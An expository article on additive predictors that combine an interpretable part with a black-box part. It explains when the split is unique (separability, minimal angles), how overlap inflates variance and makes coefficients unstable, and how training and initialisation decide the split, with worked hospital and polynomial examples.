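# Splitting a predictor into an interpretable part and a black-box part: when the split is unique and what it means

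## What does it mean to split a predictor into an interpretable part and a black-box part?

A predictor is a function that estimates an outcome from the recorded facts about a case. A hospital might use one to estimate, from a patient's record, how many days the patient will stay. Some predictors are interpretable because they consist of a few numbers with plain meanings. Others are black boxes, so large that nobody can follow how the inputs lead to the output, even with every number in view. Statisticians since the 1980s, and machine-learning researchers more recently, have built predictors that add an interpretable part to a black-box part. They want the interpretable part to serve as an explanation and the black-box part to supply the accuracy that the interpretable part lacks. Whether this works depends on what determines the interpretable part's share of the sum, since the same sum can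 be split in many ways.

### The additive form

The simplest readable predictor is a linear function: a constant, plus each input multiplied by a number, its coefficient. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, work through an example with Portuguese school records. Their line predicts a pupil's mathematics grade, on a scale from 0 to 20, as 10.46 plus 0.77 times the distance of the pupil's Portuguese grade from the average. Both numbers have a reading. An average pupil should get about 10.5 in mathematics, and each extra point in Portuguese goes with about three quarters of a point more. A neural network using all the recorded attributes cut the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but no single weight inside it has a reading of that kind. (Not all of the gain need come from the network's flexibility, since the line had only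 one input to work with.)

A regression tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "older than 65?", until each case lands in a leaf, and it predicts the same number for every case in that leaf. A small tree is easy to read, but in practice nobody reads a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, often hundreds, each grown on a different random sample of the data.

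Wang and Zhou (2021), in *A Double Penalty Model for Interpretability*, write the combination as

h(x) = f(x) + g(x), with observed outcomes y = h(x) + ε.

Here x stands for the inputs. The interpretable part f comes from a class (set) F of functions that are easy to interpret, such as all linear functions. The black-box part g comes from a class G of functions that the investigator judges uninterpretable, such as all those a random forest can produce. The last term, ε, is noise, the variation in the outcome that no function of the inputs can predict.

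In the hospital example, let f be 5 days plus 0.1 day for every year of age above 60, and let g be a random forest that uses the full record, including age. For a woman of 70, f gives 6 days. The forest adds 1.5 days for her kidney disease and an earlier operation, so h is 7.5 days. She goes home after 9 days, and the remaining 1.5 days are the noise, ε. Researchers often call g the "residual" because it is what f leaves over, which makes it easy to confuse with ε. But a second patient with an identical record would get the same g and, almost certainly, different noise.

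Sani, Nabi and colleagues (2020), in *A Semiparametric Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning*, built a predictor of this form for the length of intensive-care stays after heart surgery, using 5,665 patient records from one research hospital. It adds a linear function of nine features, including diabetes, hypertension and dialysis, to an unrestricted function of ten other measurements, such as blood transfusions and platelet count. On patients held back for testing, its root mean squared error was 53.7 hours, about 4 percent lower than the 55.9 hours for linear regression. The error for a random forest was 54.6 hours. Most coefficients stayed close to their regression values. The one for diabetes, for example, went from 5.87 to 5.95 hours, but the one for hypertension went from −1.88 to +1.79. Both hypertension coefficients are small compared with the prediction error, and the change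 of sign may be sampling variation. Still, someone who reads the coefficients as an explanation would conclude from the regression that hypertension shortens the stay and from the split model that it lengthens it.

### Functions as arrows

How much can two functions have in common? The usual measure, which Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, also use, is the mean-squared inner product

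⟨h₁, h₂⟩ = E[h₁(X) h₂(X)],

the average of the product of the two functions over the input distribution, that is, over how often each combination of input values occurs. The length ‖h‖ of a function is the square root of ⟨h, h⟩. The cosine of the angle between two functions is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths.

We can picture each function as an arrow from a common origin. If two arrows point the same way, their cosine is 1 and each function is a positive multiple of the other. Two functions are orthogonal if their average product is zero, which means their arrows are at a right angle. The class of all linear functions is a flat sheet through the origin. The projection of a function onto this sheet is the linear function with the smallest mean squared distance from it. In the picture, this is the point where a perpendicular from the arrow's tip meets the sheet.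 Subtracting the projection from the function leaves a remainder that is orthogonal to every linear function.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose patients are 50, 60 or 70 years old, equally often, and let u be age in decades counted from 60, so that u is −1, 0 or 1. Let w be a regression tree with a single split at 65, which adds nothing below that age and 3 days above it. The average product of u and w is (0 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1. Their average squares are 2/3 and 3. The cosine is therefore 1/√(2/3 × 3), about 0.71, which is an angle of 45 degrees. So a tree made of two flat steps lies only half a right angle away from a straight-line age effect. Its projection onto the straight lines is 1 + 1.5u:

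| Age | Tree w (days) | Closest straight line | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 70 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The remainder averages zero, and so does its product with u. If both functions stay the same but the mix of patients changes to half aged 70, a quarter aged 60 and a quarter aged 50, the angle between u and w falls to about 35 degrees, and the slope of the closest line rises from 1.5 to about 1.64 days per decade.

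Ordinary least-squares regression does the same thing with data. *Comment on "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" by Leo Breiman* (2021) notes that the regression estimates the best linear approximation to the true regression function, whatever that function's shape, and that its coefficients need not correspond to any process in nature.

### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data, together with the stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value for it. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) formalizes this with a set of possibilities, a map from each possibility to what we know, and a map from each possibility to the quantity we want to learn. That quantity is identifiable at a given state of knowledge if every possibility compatible with that knowledge gives it the same value. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined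 the term in 1949, used it to separate problems that come from small samples and fade as data accumulate from problems that would remain even with infinitely many observations.

A split predictor is a sum h = f + g, with f from F and g from G, and we want to recover f from the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. As Freiesleben and colleagues note, the best predictor under squared error is the average outcome among cases with the same inputs, so the joint distribution determines h wherever inputs occur. It also determines f only if all the pairs from F and G that add up to this h share the same f.

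Often they do not. *SCAN* (2026), a paper on neural networks built from sums of small components, gives a two-line example:

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2).

The two sides agree at every point, but if f is the linear part, x₁ raises the prediction on the left and lowers it on the right. The same function equals a·x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 1 − a) for any number a, so the set of coefficients compatible with the data, which Basse and Bojinov would call the identification region, is the whole number line. A larger sample does not shrink it. *SCAN* therefore imposes a further condition on the fitted components before using them for interpretation.

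The split is not unique because of the classes the two parts are drawn from, not because of this particular h. If the black-box part can only be a multiple of x₁x₂, the left-hand split is the only one, as long as the inputs vary enough. Wang and Zhou's general condition for uniqueness, called separability, requires the cosine between any member of F and any member of G to be at most some fixed number below 1.

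### Recovering components and dividing a predictor

People who split predictors have one of two tasks in mind, and the words they use for both are much the same.

In the first task, the components exist in the world. For example, each decade of age might slow healing by a day, while complications separately lengthen the stay in some complex way. Then there is a right answer, so at most one of two different splits with the same sum can be correct. Wang and Zhou's formal set-up fits this task, since two unknown functions generate the outcomes and the statistician tries to estimate them from noisy data.

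In the second task, the analyst starts with a fitted predictor and divides it into parts. For example, the hospital wants to know how much of its forest is a straight-line effect of age. The analyst chooses a rule for the split, such as projection, and the answer is correct if the computation is. There is no true split to recover, because the forest was never made of a line and a remainder. Selbæk and Hammer use this approach to measure how much of a fitted black box's variance a sum of one-feature functions can reproduce. With independent features, the best such sum is a projection, and the share it reproduces depends only on the fitted predictor and the input distribution, not on the actual outcomes.

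The two answers can be far apart, as the numbers above show. Suppose the true age effect is u, one day per decade, and the true black-box part is the tree w. Their sum is −1, 0 and 4 days at the three ages. The projection of that sum onto straight lines has a slope of 2.5 days per decade. This is exactly the sum's linear trend, but it is 2.5 times the true healing effect because the projection also includes the tree's linear component.

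Freiesleben and colleagues draw a closely related distinction between "model audit", which is learning about the fitted model, and "scientific inference", which is learning about the phenomenon, and they insist that the two must not be conflated. For example, a model's behavior on combinations of inputs that never occur may matter to an auditor but is of no use to a scientist. They think a fitted predictor can teach a scientist something, provided that the best possible predictor, plus some knowledge of how the inputs are distributed, would answer the scientist's question. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) similarly argues that the right method for crediting a prediction to individual features depends on whether one wants to describe the model or the phenomenon.

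### Why split, and who decides what is readable

People usually split a predictor this way to keep the accuracy of a black box while showing the main effects. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, give the example of a predicted income of $150,000. The interpretable part attributes $40,000 to a doctorate, $80,000 to a computer science degree and $20,000 to working in California. The black box adds the remaining $10,000 for interactions between features. In a survey of 57 people, the combined models were about as easy to understand as linear ones. The journal version, *PIE*, defends leaving the black-box part unexplained by citing earlier research for the claim that interpretability does not require exposing every detail.

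Wang and colleagues measure how interpretable such a model is by dividing the share of variation that f explains alone by the share that f + g explains. This ratio is sensible if there is only one split, but when many splits give the same predictions, each has its own ratio, and the same model can look more or less interpretable depending on which split is used.

Whether the black-box part improves accuracy also needs checking in each case. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) points out that a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity is bound to appear if we compare only overly simple models with overly complex ones. On one of Wang and Zhou's two datasets, about the progression of diabetes, a sparse linear part alone predicted roughly as well as the sum of the two parts. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) goes further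 and calls the trade-off an artefact of model design. However, its argument relies on adding a residual to an interpretable model, which restores the accuracy of the whole but leaves the residual opaque.

Somebody has to choose what counts as interpretable. Wang and Zhou say that the line between the two parts is arbitrary and left to the investigator. Sani and colleagues follow clinical practice, taking their nine interpretable features from the Parsonnet score, a points system that heart surgeons already use to judge risk. They concede that some of the features in the black-box part also have scientific interpretations and could have gone in the interpretable part. Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability relative to a "target entity", which might be an expert, a group of people or another AI. Any claim that a split is unique therefore holds only for a particular choice of F and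 G, which the data do not determine.

### Hybrids that route cases

Another family of models also pairs an interpretable model with a black box, but only one of them makes each prediction, so there is no sum to split. In *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019), each case goes first to the interpretable model. One version uses two lists of rules. A case that satisfies a rule on the first list gets a positive prediction, a case that satisfies only rules on the second gets a negative one, and a case that no rule covers goes to the black box. Wang and Lin call the share of cases that the interpretable model handles the hybrid's transparency. In the hospital, a short rule might handle routine operations on younger patients and leave everyone else to the forest. Wang and colleagues describe routing hybrids as partitioning the feature space and additive models as partitioning the output.

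For a patient whom the rule covers, the rule is the entire prediction, so no black-box part can offset it. Predictions for the other patients have no interpretable part. A milder ambiguity remains about which inputs go to which part. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) shows four hybrids that give identical predictions everywhere but send different regions of the input space to the simple model. Because the four are equally accurate, Ferry and colleagues propose choosing the region for which their theoretical bound on the error is tightest.

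## When is there only one way to make the split?

Suppose that a predictor h splits in two ways, as f₁ + g₁ and as f₂ + g₂, where f₁ and f₂ belong to F and g₁ and g₂ belong to G. Moving terms across gives

f₁ − f₂ = g₂ − g₁.

The left side is a difference of two members of F, and the right side is a difference of two members of G. If the splits are different, neither side is zero. Conversely, we can build a predictor with two splits from any nonzero function that is both a difference of two members of F and a difference of two members of G. So every sum f + g has only one split exactly when the differences within F and the differences within G have only the zero function in common.

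"Equal" here means equal at the inputs that occur. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge, 2026) studies time-series models in which one variable scales the effect of another through a factor called a gate. Suppose two gates are e^(ax) and e^(bz), and z is exactly twice x in all the data. The product of the gates is then e^((a+2b)x), so a = 3 with b = 1 fits exactly as well as a = 1 with b = 2. Taking logarithms turns the product into an additive split, ax + bz, with the same ambiguity. The two choices of a and b disagree only at inputs where z is not twice x, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish them.

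The condition is simpler for linear spaces, classes that contain every sum and multiple of their members. The difference of two members is then also a member, so the split is unique exactly when F and G share only the zero function. Linear functions form a linear space, and so do polynomials up to a given degree. Trees with a limited number of leaves do not, because the sum of two small trees is usually a bigger tree.

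### Separability

Wang and Zhou also begin with shared functions. They point out that if some nonzero function w belonged to both classes, f + w and g − w would be another split of the same predictor. Separability asks for more. In symbols, it requires a number c below 1 such that, for every f in F and every g in G,

|⟨f, g⟩| ≤ c ‖f‖ ‖g‖.

According to their Lemma 1, separability makes the split unique, except possibly at inputs that have probability zero. The proof takes a few lines. For two splits of the same predictor, write a = f₁ − f₂ and b = g₁ − g₂. Then a + b = 0, so

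0 = ‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2⟨a, b⟩ ≥ ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2c ‖a‖ ‖b‖.

Since 2‖a‖‖b‖ ≤ ‖a‖² + ‖b‖², the right-hand side is at least (1 − c)(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²). When c < 1, that can be zero or less only if a and b are both zero. Wang and Zhou instead compare the right-hand side with (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)², and the journal version, *A Double Penalty Model for Ensemble Learning* (2022), explains why c < 1 then forces both differences to be zero.

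The smallest possible c is the cosine of the smallest angle between an arrow in F and an arrow in G, ignoring their signs. At c = 0 the classes are orthogonal. At c = 0.5 every arrow in F is at least 60 degrees from every arrow in G, and at c = 0.99 some pair may be only 8 degrees apart.

Mathematicians call this Dixmier's angle, or the minimal angle. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) uses it to decompose predictors whose inputs depend on each other, and relates it to the maximal correlation of probability theory. If F is all functions of a patient's age with average zero, and G is all such functions of blood pressure, then c is the strongest possible correlation between a function of age and a function of blood pressure. It is zero only if age and blood pressure are independent.

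A split into three or more parts may not be unique even if each pair of parts is separable. For example, take three arrows of equal length in a plane, pointing at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Any two of the lines through them are 60 degrees apart, so each pair has c = 0.5, but the middle arrow is the sum of the outer two. *When is the sum of closed subspaces of a Hilbert space closed?* (Feshchenko, 2020) proves a sufficient condition for three linear spaces: their three minimal angles must add up to more than 180 degrees. The lines in the example don't meet this condition because their angles add up to exactly 180 degrees.

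### Classes that are not linear spaces

The proof of Lemma 1 has a gap. It applies the separability inequality to the differences a and b, but the lemma assumes the inequality only for members of F and G. This is harmless when F and G are linear spaces, because they contain the differences of their members. For other classes the lemma as stated is false, and four vectors in a plane give a counterexample.

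Suppose there are only two kinds of case, equally common, so that a function is just a pair of numbers. Let F contain (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let G contain (0, 0) and (1, −1). The zero function satisfies the inequality trivially. The arrow (1, −1) is at 45 degrees to (1, 0) and at 135 degrees to (0, 1), so the absolute cosine is about 0.71 both times. The classes are therefore separable in Wang and Zhou's sense, but

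(1, 0) + (0, 0) = (0, 1) + (1, −1).

The split is not always unique here, because (1, −1) is a difference between two members of F and also between two members of G. Of the three predictors these classes can form, (1, 0) has two splits, while (0, 1) and (2, −1) have one each.

Something similar happens with quite ordinary models. Take again patients aged 50, 60 and 70, in equal numbers, with u as age in decades counted from 60. Let F be the multiples of u, and let G be the regression trees with at most one split. No such tree has an absolute cosine above 0.87 with u. Even so, one day per decade plus a tree that adds a day at age 50 gives the same predictions as no linear effect at all plus a tree that adds a day at age 70:

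| Age | Linear effect u | Tree adding a day at 50 | Their sum | Tree adding a day at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A single one-split tree cannot reproduce the straight line, but the difference of two such trees can. Similarly, the difference of two neural networks with one hidden layer of 50 units is generally a network with 100 units, so for the split to be unique, no 100-unit network can match a nonzero function in the interpretable part.

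Restricting signs can also allow more than one split. If F consists of all pairs of nonnegative numbers and G of the nonnegative multiples of (1, −1), the largest absolute cosine is still 0.71 and the double split above is still possible. An investigator imposes this kind of restriction by requiring every coefficient to be nonnegative, perhaps because a negative one would make no medical sense. Capping the overall size of the functions in a linear space is harmless, because half the difference between any two functions within the cap is also within it and points in the same direction as the full difference.

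Requiring the differences within F and the differences within G to be separable fixes the problem. The proof then works without any changes.

### What a large cosine costs

Lemma 1 gives the same verdict for c = 0.1 and c = 0.98, namely that the split is unique. With a finite amount of data the two are far apart. Wang and Zhou have an example in which c can be worked out exactly. The input x takes all values between 0 and 1 equally often, F contains multiples of x, and G contains multiples of sin(wx) for a known number w. The average product of x and sin(wx) is (sin w − w cos w)/w². Dividing by the two lengths gives

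c = 2√(3w) |sin w − w cos w| / (w² √(2w − sin 2w)).

(Wang and Zhou restrict the multipliers to between 0 and 10, so these are not linear spaces either. Here it does no harm, because the difference of two multiples of x is still a multiple of x, and the absolute cosine ignores its sign.)

| w | c | Smallest angle | Variance inflation, 1/(1 − c²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.978 | 12° | 23 |
| 3 | 0.828 | 34° | 3.2 |
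| 3.5 | 0.615 | 52° | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.304 | 72° | 1.1 |

The shapes of the curves explain the numbers. With w = 2, the sine climbs until x is about 0.79 and then barely dips, so it looks much like a straight line through the origin. With w = 4, it peaks near 0.39, crosses zero and ends well below it. The sine and the line are exactly orthogonal at w ≈ 4.49. As w shrinks, the sine straightens out, and at w = 1 the variance inflation is already about 480.

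The variance inflation factor measures how much a coefficient's sampling variance grows because other terms are in the model. If the line were the only term, the variance of its estimated slope would be σ²/(n‖x‖²), where σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of observations. With the sine also in the model, we can estimate the slope only from the part of x that no multiple of the sine can reproduce, which has mean square (1 − c²)‖x‖². The variance is therefore 1/(1 − c²) times as large, and we need that many times as much data to get the same precision. This is an example of partialling out, which means removing from x what the sine can predict and estimating the slope from the rest.

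In Wang and Zhou's simulations the true slope is 1, the true multiplier of the sine is 3, the noise has variance 0.1 and there are 50 observations. With the inputs spread evenly, the standard error of the slope works out at about 0.08 when w = 4 and about 0.37 when w = 2. So at w = 2 an estimated slope of 0.6 or 1.4 would be nothing unusual. (The same overlap slowed down their fitting procedure, from 10 rounds to about 490.)

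The predictions barely change. Suppose that at w = 2 the slope is 0.37 too high and the multiplier of the sine is 0.27 too low. The two errors nearly cancel, and the sum changes by only about 0.045 in root mean square, against noise of about 0.32. The accuracy of h alone would not reveal that the slope was off by more than a third.

### Unique but unstable

Suppose F and G are linear spaces that share only the zero function, and each has finite dimension, meaning that a fixed, finite number of coefficients describes every function in it. Then c is below 1, because some pair of arrows attains the smallest angle, and if that angle were zero, the same arrow would lie in both spaces. With infinitely many dimensions, there may be no closest pair, and the angles can shrink towards zero without reaching it, so c can equal 1.

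Polynomials provide a case that we can compute. Let x again run evenly from 0 to 1, let F be the multiples of x, and let G be the polynomials made of x², x³ and so on up to x^d. The two classes never share a nonzero function. If h = βx + g, then β is simply the slope of h at x = 0, because all the higher powers are flat there. Almira (2007), in *Müntz Type Theorems I*, gives the exact mean-squared distance from one power of x to the combinations of other powers. Putting in the exponents 2 to d yields

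√(1 − c²) = 6 / (d(d + 1)(d + 2)).

| Highest power d | c | Variance inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.968 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.9996 | 1,225 |
| 10 | 0.99999 | 48,400 |

With powers up to the tenth, there is a polynomial whose x-coefficient is 1 but whose values have a root mean square of only 0.0026. If h is a length of stay in days, adding this polynomial changes the predictions by a few minutes and the coefficient by a whole day. Now let G contain all polynomials that begin at x². G still contains no nonzero multiple of x, so the split is still unique. But c = 1, and there is no longer a bound on the variance inflation, because the coefficient of x is the slope at x = 0 and mean squared distance does not control the slope at a single point.

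An infinite-dimensional black-box part does not by itself make the variance inflation infinite. Müntz proved in 1914, in a theorem that Almira surveys, that a set of powers can approximate every function only if the reciprocals of the exponents add up to infinity. The reciprocals of 2, 3, 4 and so on do, but those of the squares 4, 9, 16 and so on do not. A black-box part built only from powers with these square exponents gives a c of about 0.988 and a variance inflation of about 41, which is poor but finite.

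Feshchenko shows that the defect in the polynomial example can occur even when both classes are closed, meaning that they contain all their limits. The G in the polynomial example is not closed, because it contains functions arbitrarily close to x but not x itself. Adding those limits would bring in x, and the split would no longer be unique. In outline, Feshchenko's construction takes infinitely many separate planes and draws a red line and a blue line in each, with the angle between them shrinking towards zero from one plane to the next. F consists of everything built from the red lines, and G of everything built from the blue ones. Both are closed, and they share only zero because the two lines are distinct in every plane. But the angle between a red line and the blue line in its plane can be as small as we like.

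Such a case goes wrong because the sum of the two classes is not closed. Sums f + g can come as close as we like to some predictors that have no split themselves, and as they do, the two parts grow without limit while nearly cancelling. Il Idrissi and colleagues, like Feshchenko, quote the theorem that, for closed linear spaces, c is below 1 exactly when the two spaces share only zero and their sum is closed. For spaces assembled from layers, like the planes above, *Topological isomorphisms for some universal operator algebras* (2012) gives a matching rule that the sum is closed exactly when the cosines in the successive layers do not approach 1.

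When c is below 1, a small change in h can cause only a limited change in the parts. The inequality in the proof of Lemma 1 already contains the bound. If two predictors differ by a small function, and their parts differ by a and b, then

(1 − c)(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²) ≤ ‖a + b‖².

Feshchenko proves a version for any number of parts. The bound for the interpretable part alone is ‖a‖ ≤ ‖a + b‖/√(1 − c²), where 1/√(1 − c²) is the square root of the variance inflation.

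Geometrically, splitting h means projecting it onto F at a slant, which Il Idrissi and colleagues call an oblique projection. It moves h parallel to G until it meets F, rather than along a perpendicular to F. In the earlier example with the tree w, where h was −1, 0 and 4 days at the three ages, the perpendicular projection gave a slope of 2.5 days per decade. Moving parallel to w gives 1 day per decade, the true healing effect. The smaller the angle between F and G, the farther h has to move, and the more the projection magnifies any error in h.

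Wang and Zhou claim that if the classes are not separable, the two parts are not identifiable. They argue that the classes then contain functions f′ and g′ that are almost equal, so that replacing f by f − f′ and g by g + g′ hardly changes the sum. But "hardly" matters here. In the polynomial example the classes are not separable, and yet the distribution of the data determines β, which is what Basse and Bojinov's definition asks for. Their argument does establish a limit on estimation. At any sample size there are pairs of splits that the data cannot reliably tell apart although their coefficients differ by a full unit, so no sample is large enough for every black-box part in G. (For their leading example, a linear function plus a neural network, the split fails to be unique for a plainer reason whenever the network can produce linear functions itself.)

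*A Double Penalty Model for Ensemble Learning* proves that the estimates of both parts converge to the truth when the classes are separable, of bounded size and reasonably smooth. The proof again uses separability for differences. The squared error shrinks like n^(−2ν/(2ν + p)), where p is the number of inputs and ν measures the smoothness of the rougher class, normally the black-box one. With one input and ν = 2, ten times as much data divides this rate by about six. The constant c does not affect the rate, but the proof multiplies the squared error by 1 − c, so the guarantee is weak when c is near 1. The interpretable part gets only this slower rate even if it is much smoother than the black box, and Wang and Zhou could not say whether that is unavoidable.

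Kuskova and colleagues observed a gradual loss of this kind in simulated data. The task was to identify which variables modulate the effects of which others. With independent modulators and 25,000 time steps, all five fits were correct. They then increased the correlation between the two true modulators. At a correlation of 0.99, none of ten fits identified the right ones, even though the two variables were still not identical.

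### Where the constant goes

Most practical models violate the condition for a trivial reason: both classes contain all constants. A linear function usually has a constant term, and a random forest can predict a constant. Then c equals 1, and adding 5 days to f and subtracting 5 days from g leaves every prediction unchanged.

The remedy is to assign the constant to one part, usually by giving it to f and requiring g to average zero over the input distribution. Among functions that average zero, the cosine is the ordinary correlation, which can differ a good deal from the cosine before centring. For example, among regression trees that split only at age 65, for patients aged 50, 60 and 70, those that average zero are the multiples of (−1, −1, 2). Their correlation with u is about 0.87, an angle of 30 degrees. The angle between u and the tree w, with values 0, 0 and 3, was 45 degrees because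 a third of w's mean square came from its average. Once the model has a constant term, the variance inflation for the age slope is therefore 4, rather than the 2 implied by 45 degrees.

The constant in f depends on the input distribution because the average of the black-box part does. Suppose the black-box part is w. When the three ages are equally common, w averages 1 day, so we add 1 day to the constant in f. In a hospital where half the patients are 70 and a quarter are 60, w averages 1.5 days, so the constant in f is half a day higher, even though every patient's prediction is the same.

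The two spaces can share functions other than constants. The Friedrichs angle, a variant of the minimal angle that Il Idrissi and colleagues also use, is the smallest angle between what remains of the two spaces after the shared functions are removed. It measures how stable the rest of the split would be once someone has decided where the shared functions belong.

Kuskova and colleagues had to make such a decision. They give the constant its own term and centre everything else, but this does not make the split unique when one variable modulates the effects of two others. Any function of the shared modulator can then move from one contribution to the other, even if all the inputs are independent. They conclude that the problem arises because the contributions overlap, not because the inputs are dependent. They therefore credit each source variable only with the components that involve it,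 and treat functions of the modulator alone as separate terms.

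## What fails when the black box can imitate the interpretable part?

Most black boxes can produce a straight line. Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two of these units are enough to reproduce x exactly, because

x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

Two more units do the same for each additional input. So if F contains the linear functions and G contains networks of even modest size, every function in F is also in G. The cosine of a function with itself is 1, so c = 1. The same is true for another black-box class that Wang and Zhou consider, all functions with a given degree of smoothness, because linear functions have every degree of smoothness.

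The simplest example is h(x) = 2x. For any number b, we can put bx in the interpretable part and (2 − b)x in the black-box part:

| Slope in f | Slope in g | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 6 |
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| −1 | 3 | 6 |

There are infinitely many such splits, and no amount of data can distinguish between them. With ten inputs, ten slopes are undetermined. The problem remains when the true predictor is nonlinear. Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2021), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, show that any linear part of the network can be moved into the regression, whatever nonlinear part remains.

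### Trees and forests

A regression tree cannot produce a sloping line, because its predictions are flat within each leaf. But it can come close, and for an evenly spread input we can work out how close. Let x be uniform on an interval of length 1 centred on zero, and cut the interval into K leaves of equal width. The variance of x is 1/12 over the whole interval and 1/(12K²) inside a leaf. The tree that best imitates x predicts the average of x in each leaf, so it misses only the variation inside the leaves, which is a share 1/K² of the total. Its correlation with x is therefore

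c = √(1 − 1/K²),

and the variance inflation, 1/(1 − c²), is exactly K². The reason is that the tree can set the level of each leaf freely. Differences between leaves then tell us nothing about the slope, and we have to estimate it from differences between patients in the same leaf.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with ages spread evenly from 40 to 90, and the noise in length of stay has a standard deviation of 3 days. The table gives the standard error of the age slope when the model also contains a tree with fixed, equal leaves.

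| Leaves | c | Variance inflation | Standard error (days per decade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tree | – | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.866 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.980 | 25 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 100 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.9998 | 2,500 | 3.3 |

If the true effect is one day per decade, a model with ten leaves could easily return an estimate of −0.2 or 2.2. With 1,000 patients, it estimates the slope about as precisely as a plain regression would with 10. The last row assumes exact ages. If the hospital records age in whole years, 50 leaves are enough to give each age its own leaf. The tree then matches the line at every age that occurs, so c is 1 and the slope is as arbitrary as in the 2x example.

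Real trees have split points fitted to the data. For an evenly spread input, equal leaves already imitate a line best, so moving the split points does not raise the highest cosine a single tree can have with the line. But uniqueness depends on the differences between trees, and two ten-leaf trees with different split points can differ by a step function with 19 levels. For these differences, c is 0.9986 and the inflation is 361.

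Averaging many trees adds far more steps. A hundred ten-leaf trees have up to 900 split points between them, so their average can be any step function with 901 levels, and the inflation for that class is about 812,000. This is a limit for the class, and an actual forest does not use all of this freedom because it grows its trees by a fixed recipe from overlapping samples of the same data. But people often grow the trees in a forest until each leaf holds only a few cases, which gives far more than ten leaves per tree.

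If the number of leaves is unlimited, c is 1 even for exact ages. Step functions can come as close as we like to a sloping line but never equal it, so the split is unique but unstable, as with the polynomials that begin at x².

An analyst can look for this problem by holding the slope at some value b, fitting the best black-box part for that b, recording the error, and repeating this for other values of b. The resulting curve is the profile loss, which Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, uses to describe scientific equations combined with neural networks. If the curve is nearly flat, the data do not determine the parameter. In the tree example, with β as the true slope and σ² as the noise variance, the profile loss is

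J(b) = σ² + (b − β)² Var(x)/K².

For the hospital with ten leaves, removing the age effect from f altogether raises the mean squared error from 9 to only 9.02. With a network that contains the straight lines, the curve is completely flat. Takeishi points out that this can happen to a parameter that the data would pin down if the scientific equation stood alone. He adds that the usual penalty on the size of a network's weights is known to do little for estimating such parameters. (Other penalties can single out one split.)

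### How training divides the effect

If all splits fit equally well, something other than the data determines which one the software returns. In the 2x example we can see what it is. Let f be bx, let the black-box part be mx, and train both by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each number a little in the direction that reduces the squared error. The error depends only on b + m, so every step changes b and m by the same amount. Their sum moves to 2, but their difference never changes. If they start at b₀ and m₀, training ends at

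b = 1 + (b₀ − m₀)/2.

Starting from b₀ = 0.6 and m₀ = −0.4, we get a slope of 1.5. If we swap the two starting values, we get 0.5. Software usually draws starting values at random, so the reported slope depends on the random seed, and more data does not reduce this variation.

The split also depends on how fast each part learns. If both start at zero and m changes three times as fast as b, the interpretable part ends up with a slope of 0.5 and the black-box part with 1.5. In a real network, the linear portion depends on many weights in several layers, so there is no simple formula for its share. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, argues that learning to reproduce the input gets harder as networks get deeper, which is a reason to include an explicit linear part even though the network could express it. This difficulty also means that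 the architecture can affect a coefficient that is supposed to describe patients or borrowers.

Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2021) ran almost the same experiment in the tutorial for *deepregression*, a software package that fits semi-structured networks. They generated 1,000 observations from y = 2x plus noise with variance 1, and gave x to both a linear term and a neural network. Ordinary regression estimated the slope at 2.010, but the combined model estimated it at 0.907. When the package forced the network to be orthogonal to x, the estimate was 2.002. The standard error of the regression slope is about 0.03, so 0.907 is roughly 35 standard errors from the true slope, too far for sampling variation to explain. If the combined model fitted the data well, the network must have supplied the remaining slope of about 1.1. This was a single run, and another seed might have given a quite different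 estimate.

Rügamer ran a larger simulation with 1, 3 or 10 linear effects and 100 or 1,000 observations. The true coefficients were evenly spaced between −2.5 and 2.5. The network had two hidden layers of 100 and 50 ReLU units, and training randomly switched off a fifth of them at a time to limit overfitting. Without any constraint on the network, the root mean squared error of the coefficients was above 1.5 in most settings. Reporting zero for all ten coefficients, without using the data, would have given an error of about 1.6. Versions of the same model that kept the two parts orthogonal generally recovered the coefficients well, so neither the noise nor the sample size explains the errors. When Rügamer replaced the linear effects with curves, the unconstrained model again had trouble estimating them.

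Overlap sometimes does less damage. Rügamer fitted a semi-structured network to the delays of about 120 million US flights from 1987 to 2008. The interpretable part had curves for inputs such as the year, the distance and the scheduled times, and the network received the same information. He then moved everything that the curves could express out of the network and into the curves. Most curves barely changed, but the effects of scheduled departure and arrival time became clearly larger. The original curves had therefore understated how much delays depend on the time of day, even with so many flights in the data, and a reader could not have told from them that these two were wrong.

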